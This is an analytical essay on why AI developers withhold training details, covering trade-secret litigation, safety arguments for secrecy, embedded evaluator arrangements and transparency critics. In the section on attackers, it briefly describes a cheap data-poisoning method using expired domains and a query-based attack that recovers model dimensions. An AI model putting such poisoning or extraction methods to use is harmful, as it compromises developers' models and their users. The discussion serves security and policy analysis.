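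xAI has used this tool more than once. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging theft of secrets about Grok, and a month later it brought its suit against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), the complaint counted at least eight employees whom OpenAI had hired, and alleged that it offered two engineers large sums to bring source code with them.

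Trade secret claims are hard to prove, because the evidence that a rival used a secret is usually inside the rival's company. A judge dismissed xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI for good in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the people it hired. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in August, complaining of an "impossibly high" bar.

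If lawsuits rarely recover a stolen recipe, a developer has more reason to keep it from getting out. For a developer, compulsory publication is worse than theft, because the developer cannot sue a rival for reading a public summary.

### The limits that trade-secret law sets

A trade secret has to be a particular piece of information, but xAI has mostly named categories. In February 2026 it told the court that it must protect the quantity and sources of its data and the "unique make-up of its datasets", according to MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026). California answers that xAI has not identified one specific secret the law would make it publish. The trial judge found xAI's pleading "generalized" and "abstract", in a passage quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

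xAI replies that the fault lies with the law. AB 2013 asks for a "high-level summary" without defining it, and xAI says it can't tell whether this means 100 words or 100 pages. This is a fair complaint, since a company can hardly list the secrets it would lose before it knows how much it has to reveal. But it could still have described one secret to the judge in confidence. And xAI has already posted a limited disclosure that, by its own account, gives away no trade secrets. Its loss remains hypothetical unless California demands more.

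It also replies that judges already treat training data as valuable. It cites a protective order in a copyright case against OpenAI and a ruling, in a case against the image-generator company Stability AI, that disclosing training data "raises serious competitive concerns". These are evidence that the data deserves some protection, but weaker evidence that a summary does, because a litigant who inspects the data sees far more than a reader of a summary, and because courts can also protect commercial information that is not a trade secret.

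Trade secret law also does not protect what people in the industry already know. In *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, a Texas case about self-driving trucks, a company claimed the arrangement of its trucks' sensors as a secret after showing investors the sensors' types and positions. The court answered that the sensors could be "no more secret than side-view mirrors" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*).

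The rule on novel combinations of public information helps xAI protect a mixture of sources, but not the individual sources that are already familiar. Justia and the Government Publishing Office, which xAI gives as examples of less obvious legal sources, are well known to American lawyers, so a competitor building a legal model would probably think of them too. Claimants may also have more to prove than some had hoped. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports a ruling that the company accused of taking secrets does not have to prove it could have discovered them lawfully.

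The Texas case also shows how a secret can lose value without anyone leaking it. CreateAI had paid people to label huge numbers of road images because its convolutional neural networks, an older design for processing images, needed labelled data. It used several networks for different kinds of information, while Bot Auto used a single transformer, which could learn much more from unlabelled data. A former CreateAI chief executive who now worked for Bot Auto testified that the older material was "intrinsically incompatible" with the new system. The witness had an obvious interest in saying so, but in September 2026 an appeals court found that the evidence supported the conclusion that CreateAI's labelling conventions were of little use to Bot Auto.

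Brown cautions that the case does not establish a rule that outdated secrets lose protection. The court was reviewing the refusal of a temporary injunction and had other grounds for its decision. Even so, if a recipe becomes obsolete within a year or two, publishing it after that does the developer little harm, and a delay before disclosure could protect most of the original investment. This weakens xAI's objection to covering old models. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and had reached Grok-4 by July 2025, so the details of how it trained Grok-1 may no longer be worth much.

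A defender of secrecy has two answers. First, by the formula above, a lead of ten months can earn back the cost of the experiments even if the secret is worthless in the eleventh, so rapid decay is no reason to publish at release. Second, data may stay useful longer than design. CreateAI's labels were of little use to a transformer, but a good archive of legal briefs could help train successive generations of language models. If xAI still uses sources that it found for Grok-1, rivals could learn something about the current Grok from a list of them. This second answer supports keeping unusual sources secret, but the case for withholding the rest of an old recipe, such as its layer count or its total number of tokens, is much weaker.

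## The case for secrecy on safety grounds

When a competitive secret gets out, the developer bears most of the loss. The safety case for secrecy is about harm to everyone else. Companies have usually made it in a phrase, such as the "safety implications" that OpenAI cited in the GPT-4 report, and the phrase can stand for at least three arguments:

1. Published methods help people build dangerous systems.
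2. Published methods help rivals catch up, which leaves less time for safety work.
3. Published details help attackers steal a model or tamper with it.

A good reason to withhold a training technique may not justify withholding figures on electricity use.

### Helping people build dangerous systems

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off users. It can't do this with someone who has built a similar model from its published instructions, and it can't take the instructions back. If a cheap training method would let a small group build a model that helps design a pathogen, keeping the method secret may be the only safeguard.

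The argument over GPT-2 in 2019 was partly about whether withholding details on safety grounds works. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and of keeping academics from studying the model. OpenAI had held back the weights but described the method, and by August two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own version of the full-size model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. A sceptic could conclude that the secrecy had been pointless, while a defender could reply that OpenAI should have withheld the method instead, since describing it made the copy possible. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, at least with a model that weak.

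Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the decision to publish research should depend on whether it would help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Publication helps defenders a lot when it leads them to a fix that works and that they can spread quickly.

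Computer security has a strong tradition of publishing flaws, because a software company can often write a patch and send it to its users within days. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply borrowing that tradition. Many misuses of AI exploit people or institutions, and a software patch can't stop a reader from believing a fake news article. They argued that nobody should assume publishing AI research favours defenders, though they did not conclude that it generally favours attackers.

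By these criteria, the riskiest details to publish about a frontier model are probably the techniques that make training cheaper. A lone criminal can't use a method that needs $100 million worth of chips, though a hostile government could. A technique that produces the same abilities for a hundredth of the cost puts them within reach of many more people. Some details of data filtering could be dangerous too. If a developer removes documents that explain how to make weapons, publishing a list of those documents would show people where to find instructions, but disclosing that it removes them would not.

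### Shortening the time for safety work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument about rivals in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer with a ten-month lead can spend three months making its next model safer and still be first. If publishing its methods reduces that lead to two months, it must either cut the safety work short or let a rival overtake it, and the rival may be less careful.

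This lead, T, which limited a developer's spending on experiments in the competitive case, also limits how long a developer can pause for safety and still stay ahead.

Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in the long term too. He worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race between developers closer at the time when advanced AI arrives.

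*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of a race to build advanced AI. Each team in the model chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Surprisingly, the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If that holds in the real world, companies are publishing some of the wrong things. Developers advertise benchmark scores with nearly every release, and those scores show how close rivals are much more directly than parameter counts do.

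The argument also assumes that a leader will use its lead to improve safety, when it could use the same months to make a more powerful model. Some evidence favours the companies. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

But Cotra also describes a drawback of secrecy that the argument leaves out. AI companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published documents. Researchers read rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring a model, but usually find too little detail to help much. One company's secrecy can therefore slow safety work at the others.

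Bostrom's distinction suggests that publishing safety techniques and withholding other details would help. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

### Helping attackers steal or tamper with a model

Data poisoning is the best example of an attack that depends on knowing a model's details. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that for about $60 they could have tampered with 0.01% of either of two large public image collections. The collections were lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired. An attacker could buy those domains and put up different images for developers to download. A full list of the sites that a developer crawls, with the dates, could allow the same attack on a language model. This supports Google's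 explanation that it withholds information about its data because of the risk of poisoning. However, the risk is a reason to withhold a detailed, current list, not the fact that a model trained on Wikipedia, which any attacker would guess.

Secrecy about architecture gives weaker protection. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used less than $20 of queries to recover the final layers of two small OpenAI models, which revealed the models' width. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 but left it out of the paper.

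Security engineers have long followed the rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the key is the file of weights. A thief who knows the parameter count knows roughly how large a file to look for, but still has to get past the same defences. Hiding the count might slow the thief slightly, but a developer that had to rely on it would have inadequate security.

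### Which details the arguments cover

Putting the arguments next to the facts that developers withhold gives roughly this picture:

| Detail | Helps build dangerous systems | Speeds up rivals | Helps an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes, especially if it cuts costs | Yes | Sometimes |
| Architecture | A little | Yes | A little |
| Exact data sources and proportions | A little | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can alter the sources |
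| List of hazardous documents removed | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Training compute | Hardly | A little | No |
| Total energy use | No | Hardly | No |
| Presence of copyrighted books | No | No | No |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the training method, which could plausibly matter under all three arguments, but it covers only the working details. Disclosing that a model was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning would help nobody, because that is true of nearly every frontier model.

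Training compute is a harder case. From the figure, a rival can learn how much compute a developer used but little about how to use it well. Google objected that outsiders could combine the figure with other numbers. Outsiders could also work from energy use, dividing it by the power each chip draws to get a rough number of chip-hours, and from that a rough estimate of compute. A developer could avoid this by rounding the figure or by reporting a yearly total for all its models.

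None of the arguments for secrecy justifies withholding whether a model's training data includes copyrighted books. Rivals already know that books are useful, and admitting to having used them does not help an attacker. The admission could be expensive for the developer in court, but that harm concerns neither competition nor safety.

### When safety and profit recommend the same thing

Safety and competition usually both give a leading developer reason to keep model details secret. Secrecy lengthens the developer's lead over its rivals, which brings both more profit and more time for safety work. An outsider who sees the company withhold its training method therefore can't tell which reason motivated it.

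Safety and competitive reasons for secrecy can overlap, as a recent evaluation of Anthropic shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company could want such details removed because it feared a dangerous race or because it feared losing customers.

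In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information might help people who want to do harm and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". This wording most naturally means that Anthropic regards compute and training information as commercial secrets. That fits both the purely commercial reason it gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index for 27 items and Ilya Sutskever's remark in 2023 that competition was the more pressing reason for withholding details of GPT-4.

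Defenders of secrecy argue that a safety reason for withholding details can be sound even when it also serves a company's commercial interests. A chemical company that keeps the recipe for a new explosive secret protects both its profits and the public, and its profit motive doesn't make the recipe any safer to publish.

This reply is right, but if motives don't settle the matter, the developer has to say what harm would follow from publishing each detail. OpenAI didn't explain this in its single sentence about GPT-4.

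### Sharing secrets with evaluators

All three safety arguments concern what happens when information reaches the public or a rival. They give little reason to withhold it from a few evaluators or officials who have promised confidentiality and aren't building a competing model. The same is true of the competitive argument, so giving evaluators access doesn't show whether a company cares more about safety or profit. But refusing them access needs some other explanation, and an obvious one is that the company wants to avoid scrutiny.

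One respectable safety reason for caution is that every extra person who knows a secret could leak it. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. These incidents are a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment rather than to keep them out.

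Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

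METR's reports of November 2026 illustrate what the public learns when an evaluator has broad access but the company can make redactions. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, along with extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR was free to publish that conclusion and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

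Anthropic does well on access, but readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that this isn't good enough, because outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and reach their own view. Without it, they can't easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to redact some material to protect intellectual property. But losing most of the best evidence is a serious drawback, and outsiders can't judge whether it was necessary.

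On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's outside evaluators. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Depending on the task, they may see material including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to a company list quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI is evidently willing to show chosen outsiders the kinds of information it left out of the GPT-4 report.

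Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

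Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that lasts only six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

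OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics quickly pointed out that the assessors had received less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

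The ban on publishing results about internal models is easier to defend on safety grounds than the limits on conversations. The ban is compatible with a real safety concern because it keeps the evaluators and a board committee informed, although it hides the models the public knows least about. But an assessor who has already promised confidentiality does not endanger the public by talking to one more engineer. OpenAI may want to protect unrelated business secrets, but the limits on conversations also give it some control over what assessors hear.

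Both companies set these terms voluntarily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, can request information without a company's invitation.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The clearest recent case for withholding information on safety grounds is about cryptography and has little to do with how models are trained. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name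 the algorithms in the statement, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

The companies did publish what defenders most need to know. The US government's post-quantum standards, which it chose to withstand future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. The companies urged everyone to move to those standards quickly and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

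Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria support this decision. Nobody can patch a flaw in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected algorithms, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying, but still expect the work to take until the first half of 2027. Publishing the method now would help attackers before it helped most defenders. The companies also have no obvious commercial reason to hide the method, so there is less reason than usual to suspect that they are using safety as an excuse to protect their business.

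Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when its researchers used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic described both findings publicly and explained that they did not affect any systems in use. A company that took the safety reason seriously would publish harmless results and withhold dangerous ones in this way.

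Secrecy can only delay others, however, as it did with GPT-2. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they pointed out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Their silence about dates is harder to assess than their silence about methods. The dates might help an adversary guess how advanced a model has to be to find the weaknesses, but the public would also learn from them how long the companies and the government had known.

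## The case that confidentiality shields developers from scrutiny

Critics of AI secrecy object that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves what anyone else may know about how they make their models, though few critics would want them to publish a way of breaking the internet's cryptography. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief defending California's training-data law, arguing that transparency laws can disrupt the "information monopolies" of large technology companies (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Stephany Kim, a legal fellow at the institute, said that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know" about their systems.

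Someone who says that secrecy shields developers could be making any of three claims:

1. Motive: a company kept facts secret in order to avoid lawsuits or regulation. The best evidence would be what its staff wrote and said when they made the decision.
2. Effect: people tried to check something about a model and failed because they lacked the facts. The company's reasons don't matter for this claim.
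3. Overreach: a company claimed legal protection for more information than the law protects. Testing this means comparing each item with the definition of a trade secret.

Critics may be right about the effect of a company's secrecy but wrong about its motive, or the reverse. A company that withholds details because it honestly fears its rivals may still leave authors unable to find out whether it copied their books, while one that withholds them to avoid a lawsuit may be sued anyway.

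### Earlier disputes over secret software

Legal scholars made similar arguments long before ChatGPT. In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) wrote mainly about finance and internet companies, and suspected that some businesses keep their affairs opaque "on purpose" to avoid or confound regulation. For example, litigation revealed that some drug companies had published their most favourable studies and hidden others that raised serious safety concerns. Pasquale also noted that a company can defeat an investigator without refusing any request, for instance by handing over 30 million pages.

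Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, discusses the software that governments use in parole decisions, tax audits and welfare benefits. Its developers often treat the source code as a trade secret, so the people it affects can't inspect it. Katyal puts much of the blame on intellectual property law. On this account, the shifting boundaries of copyright and patent protection for software made secrecy the least risky choice, even for a company that didn't intend to block scrutiny.

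Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) describes developers who refuse to tell criminal defendants how their tools work, including in a death penalty case where the defence could not get the source code behind key evidence. Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because it has no historical basis, harms defendants and protects developers' interests more than necessary. *Innovating Criminal Justice* adds that developers could produce good tools for the courts without this secrecy, which contradicts the kind of argument xAI makes about investment.

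These arguments apply only partly to frontier models. Katyal mentioned the secrecy of training data only as a subject for future research. A defendant has a right to challenge the evidence, but nobody has a comparable right to know what a chatbot was trained on, so critics of AI companies have to explain who needs which facts and why.

### The objections to the GPT-4 report

Ben Schmidt, then a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, was one of the first to make this case, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) argued that people can't make informed decisions about where to avoid using a model unless they know what biases are in its training data. Schmidt told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained with no experience of snow.

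Schmidt also gave a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI had used Reddit upvotes to choose web pages for GPT-2's training data, and he very easily found awful material in a public recreation of that dataset. He could criticise this selection rule only because OpenAI had published it, and he had nothing similar to examine for GPT-4.

In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said that it was hard for a scientist to rely on results that nobody outside OpenAI could verify or replicate. Luccioni also objected that OpenAI had left out the model's emissions and the hours people spent evaluating and annotating its work. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to protect its business, but asked how researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong.

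Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more sympathetic. Whittlestone told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy, but that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions and independent third parties should have a greater role.

### What each kind of scrutiny needs

*Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), by the European think tank Open Future and a contributor from Mozilla, argues that many people besides copyright holders have a legitimate interest in training data. They include people worried about privacy or discrimination, researchers, consumers and smaller competitors.

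They don't all need the same facts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, worked out the least that a developer would have to disclose to answer each kind of question. The main cases look like this:

| Who is asking | Question | Least disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright holder | Did the developer train on my book? | A yes-or-no answer about that book |
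| Member of the public | Did it use my personal information? | A yes-or-no answer about that information |
| Privacy authority | Is there personal information in the data? | A description of the data and how the developer collected it |
| Researcher | Were these test questions in the data? | A yes-or-no answer about each question |
| Auditor | Does the data represent everyone who will use the model? | A large random sample, or all the data |

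Shen and colleagues call the yes-or-no answers "membership access". They found no current policy that requires developers to provide it.

Authors can try to find out whether a model trained on their novels by asking a chatbot to recite them. This test is inconclusive, because a model can train on a book and never reproduce it, and can also produce a passage word for word that was not in its training data. Otherwise, authors need the developer's records, which they can usually see only by suing, before they know whether they have a case. Artists had an easier time with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because its developers trained it on a public dataset, LAION-5B. Vice points out that people could check whether their own images were in it.

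European law gives people rights to see and erase the personal data that a company holds about them, but people who don't know that a developer used their posts have little reason to ask. Open Future gives the example of a company that runs an email service or a social network, whose users would want to know if it trains models on their data. A privacy authority can demand more information than the public sees, but it usually needs some reason to investigate a particular company, and secrecy makes complaints less likely.

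If a developer says only that its training data covers "many languages", an auditor can't tell whether the data neglects Yoruba speakers. The auditor can test the finished model in Yoruba, which may matter more to its users. But testing finds only the problems that someone thinks to test for, and seeing the data might show the auditor what else to test. Shen and colleagues add that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give extra weight to examples from a small group during training.

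Researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, and *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect it. Whitmer and Rashkovich work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that supports California's law in court. The organisation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) answers xAI's argument that ordinary users have no use for facts about training data. Parents may care whether a chatbot learned from abuse material, for example, and financial advisers may need to understand their tools well enough to meet their duties to clients.

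Secrecy can hide whether a company has taken a safety measure. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without information about the data, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this. A developer could let an evaluator check in confidence, without publishing a list of the removed documents.

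### A worked example: questions the model has seen before

Some invented numbers show why researchers care so much about test questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model can solve 60% of questions that are new to it. But 40 of the 100 were in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right because it has seen the answers. Its score is:

60 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.95 = 36 + 38 = 74

A rival model trained on none of the questions scores 70%. The first model scores higher, although it is worse at solving new problems.

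More generally:

S = (1 − c)u + cm

Here S is the score, c is the share of questions the model has seen, m is its success rate on those, and u is its success rate on new ones. A customer wants to know u, but the developer publishes only S. Suppose the model scores 74% on a test of 100 questions. If it has seen none of them, u is also 74%. If it has seen 40 and answers 95% of those correctly, u is 60%. A researcher who knew which 40 questions were in the training data could score the other 60 separately and find u, without seeing anything else in the dataset.

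In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a partial way they found around the problem for GPT-4. OpenAI had disclosed that the model's training data mostly ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He noticed that, on the coding contest site Codeforces, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before September 5 but none from after September 12, which strongly suggests that it had memorised solutions.

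This did not inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces result, because OpenAI had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. But Narayanan and Kapoor had no reliable way to sort the questions in the other tests by date. Their check also depended on the cut-off date, which OpenAI had published and which can't have helped rivals much.

In its own check, OpenAI had searched the training data for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each test question, then recalculated the scores without the questions it found. Narayanan and Kapoor called the check "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers.

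OpenAI concluded that the overlap made little difference. According to 1Cademy's *Contamination as a Non-Substantive Confounder in GPT-4 Exam Evaluation*, scores generally changed little and rose about as often as they fell. On the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4 scored 163 on the whole exam and 167 after OpenAI removed the 39% of questions that the model had seen. The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* objects that no human has ever taken the remaining 61% as an exam, and that the removed questions may have been the hardest. The invented example above avoids this problem because it assumes that all the questions are equally hard.

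OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-4's exam results, but nobody outside the company could search the training data more thoroughly. Researchers have since developed tests that don't require access to the data. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* describes one that hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. A model that supplies the exact wording has probably seen the question, but one that fails may still have seen it, so the test can't rule out contamination.

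### Motive: did companies want to avoid lawsuits?

Schmidt found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons for secrecy, because hiding the training data also made it harder for people to sue OpenAI as artists had sued Stability AI. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) likewise charges that developers in general became more secretive partly to "skirt liability". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought instead that OpenAI was just protecting its place in the market, which is close to the competitive reason OpenAI itself gave.

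*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* gives some support to the liability theory, reporting that the threat of litigation is a common explanation for the trend towards sharing less about training data. But organisations that work in the public interest are also sharing less, so fear of lawsuits doesn't show that a developer knows it has done wrong.

Ilya Sutskever answered in 2023 that OpenAI treated the training data like the number of parameters, and the omissions from the GPT-4 report partly support him. The parameter count wouldn't help a novelist sue, so a company that feared only lawsuits could have published it. But Sutskever also avoided saying whether the data included pirated books, which a company that feared only competitors would have had little reason to do. Both motives were probably involved. Public statements can't show how much each mattered. Internal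 documents might, but outsiders usually see those only if a court orders a company to produce them.

### Effect: did secrecy stop anyone from checking?

Developers can reply that outsiders have other ways to get the information they need. Anyone can test a finished model, and courts and regulators can demand information that isn't public. The Open Data Institute notes that in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI to document all its sources of training data. Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that having more people study models would help with safeguards, but said OpenAI already gave some academic and research institutions access.

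One of the best-known investigations of secret software supports the developers on this point. As Katyal recounts, the news organisation ProPublica examined risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It found that the formula wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica could measure this without seeing the formula, by comparing the scores with what happened afterwards.

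Critics answer that testing a model's outputs doesn't work for everything. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief from two AI policy groups and several researchers. The brief lists problems that undisclosed training data can conceal, including personal information, illegal material, test questions and bias, and argues that these "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone". That is right about whether a particular book or medical record was in the data, but less convincing about bias, which outsiders can often measure from a model's answers even if they can't explain it.

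Confidentiality does seem to shield developers from scrutiny, mostly by making scrutiny slower and more expensive. A large newspaper can afford to sue OpenAI and send experts to inspect its training data in a secure room. A freelance illustrator probably can't, and so will never find out whether they had grounds to sue.

### Overreach: did companies call too much a secret?

The charge of overclaiming legal protection applies only to companies that claim such protection. OpenAI claimed none when it left details out of the GPT-4 report, so the charge doesn't apply there.

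Open Future makes this charge against the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wanted developers' trade secrets "safeguarded at all costs" when they summarise their training data under the EU's AI Act. Open Future replies that information must be more than unknown to qualify as a trade secret, and that developers should have to justify their claims for each category of information. It argues that datasets anyone can download and open-source tools for cleaning data are not secret, and that a private archive may be secret but nobody could reconstruct it from a summary. It adds that the public interest can outweigh even a real trade secret.

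Legal scholars have made broader versions of this argument. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) propose questioning the deference given to trade secret claimants and pressing them to specify their secrets. They would also challenge the common argument that a combination of public information is itself a secret. *Into Uncharted Waters* argues that the law overprotects AI technologies in general.

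Open Future gives too little attention to the developers' best reply, xAI's argument that a rival can gain from learning which public sources were worth using. That argument supports secrecy about an exact data mixture much better than it supports xAI's claim to secrecy about nearly every source beyond the internet in general, which is closer to overreach.

### Critics who doubt that disclosure is enough

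Shen and colleagues want AI companies to be accountable, but think the laws that require companies to describe their training data are likely to disappoint. They describe three fallacies, each a failure to notice a gap between a law and its purpose.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes anything protected by copyright. For a model trained on much of the internet, the answer is almost certainly yes, so a photographer can't learn from it whether a particular picture was used. The photographer would need membership access, which is the ability to check whether a specific work is in the training data, and the law doesn't provide it.

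The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. Supporters of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues think this comparison should worry them. Random sampling by the US Food and Drug Administration in 1994 found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies responsible for food labels later stopped this kind of checking. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer in California might reasonably prefer risking the small penalty to giving copyright holders evidence for a much larger claim. False statements would also be hard to catch, because nobody can tell by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their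 data.

Even accurate information may not change what companies do, a problem called the impact gap. Most people can't make sense of long disclosures, such as the 50 forms for a federal home loan. Those who do understand may have no better model to switch to if every developer uses similar data. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. An AI developer could likewise report that its data might contain everything. Pasquale warned in 2015 that transparency rules may simply lead companies to add complexity, which can prevent understanding as effectively as secrecy does.

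Shen and colleagues want each law to have a clear purpose, a standard format and an agency with enough money to enforce it. They also want disclosures written for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else, and more research on how to verify what developers report.

Orr (2026) makes a more basic objection in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that even a complete and accurate list of sources would show what a dataset contains but not why those contents were chosen. Developers' web crawlers must prioritise some pages over others and find new ones, and research on crawlers suggests that the way they do this can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr (2024) interviewed people who build datasets and found that the datasets reflect their personal judgements and trade-offs. Documentation written afterwards tends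 to make these improvised decisions look like an orderly plan, so outsiders don't see what they could have contested.

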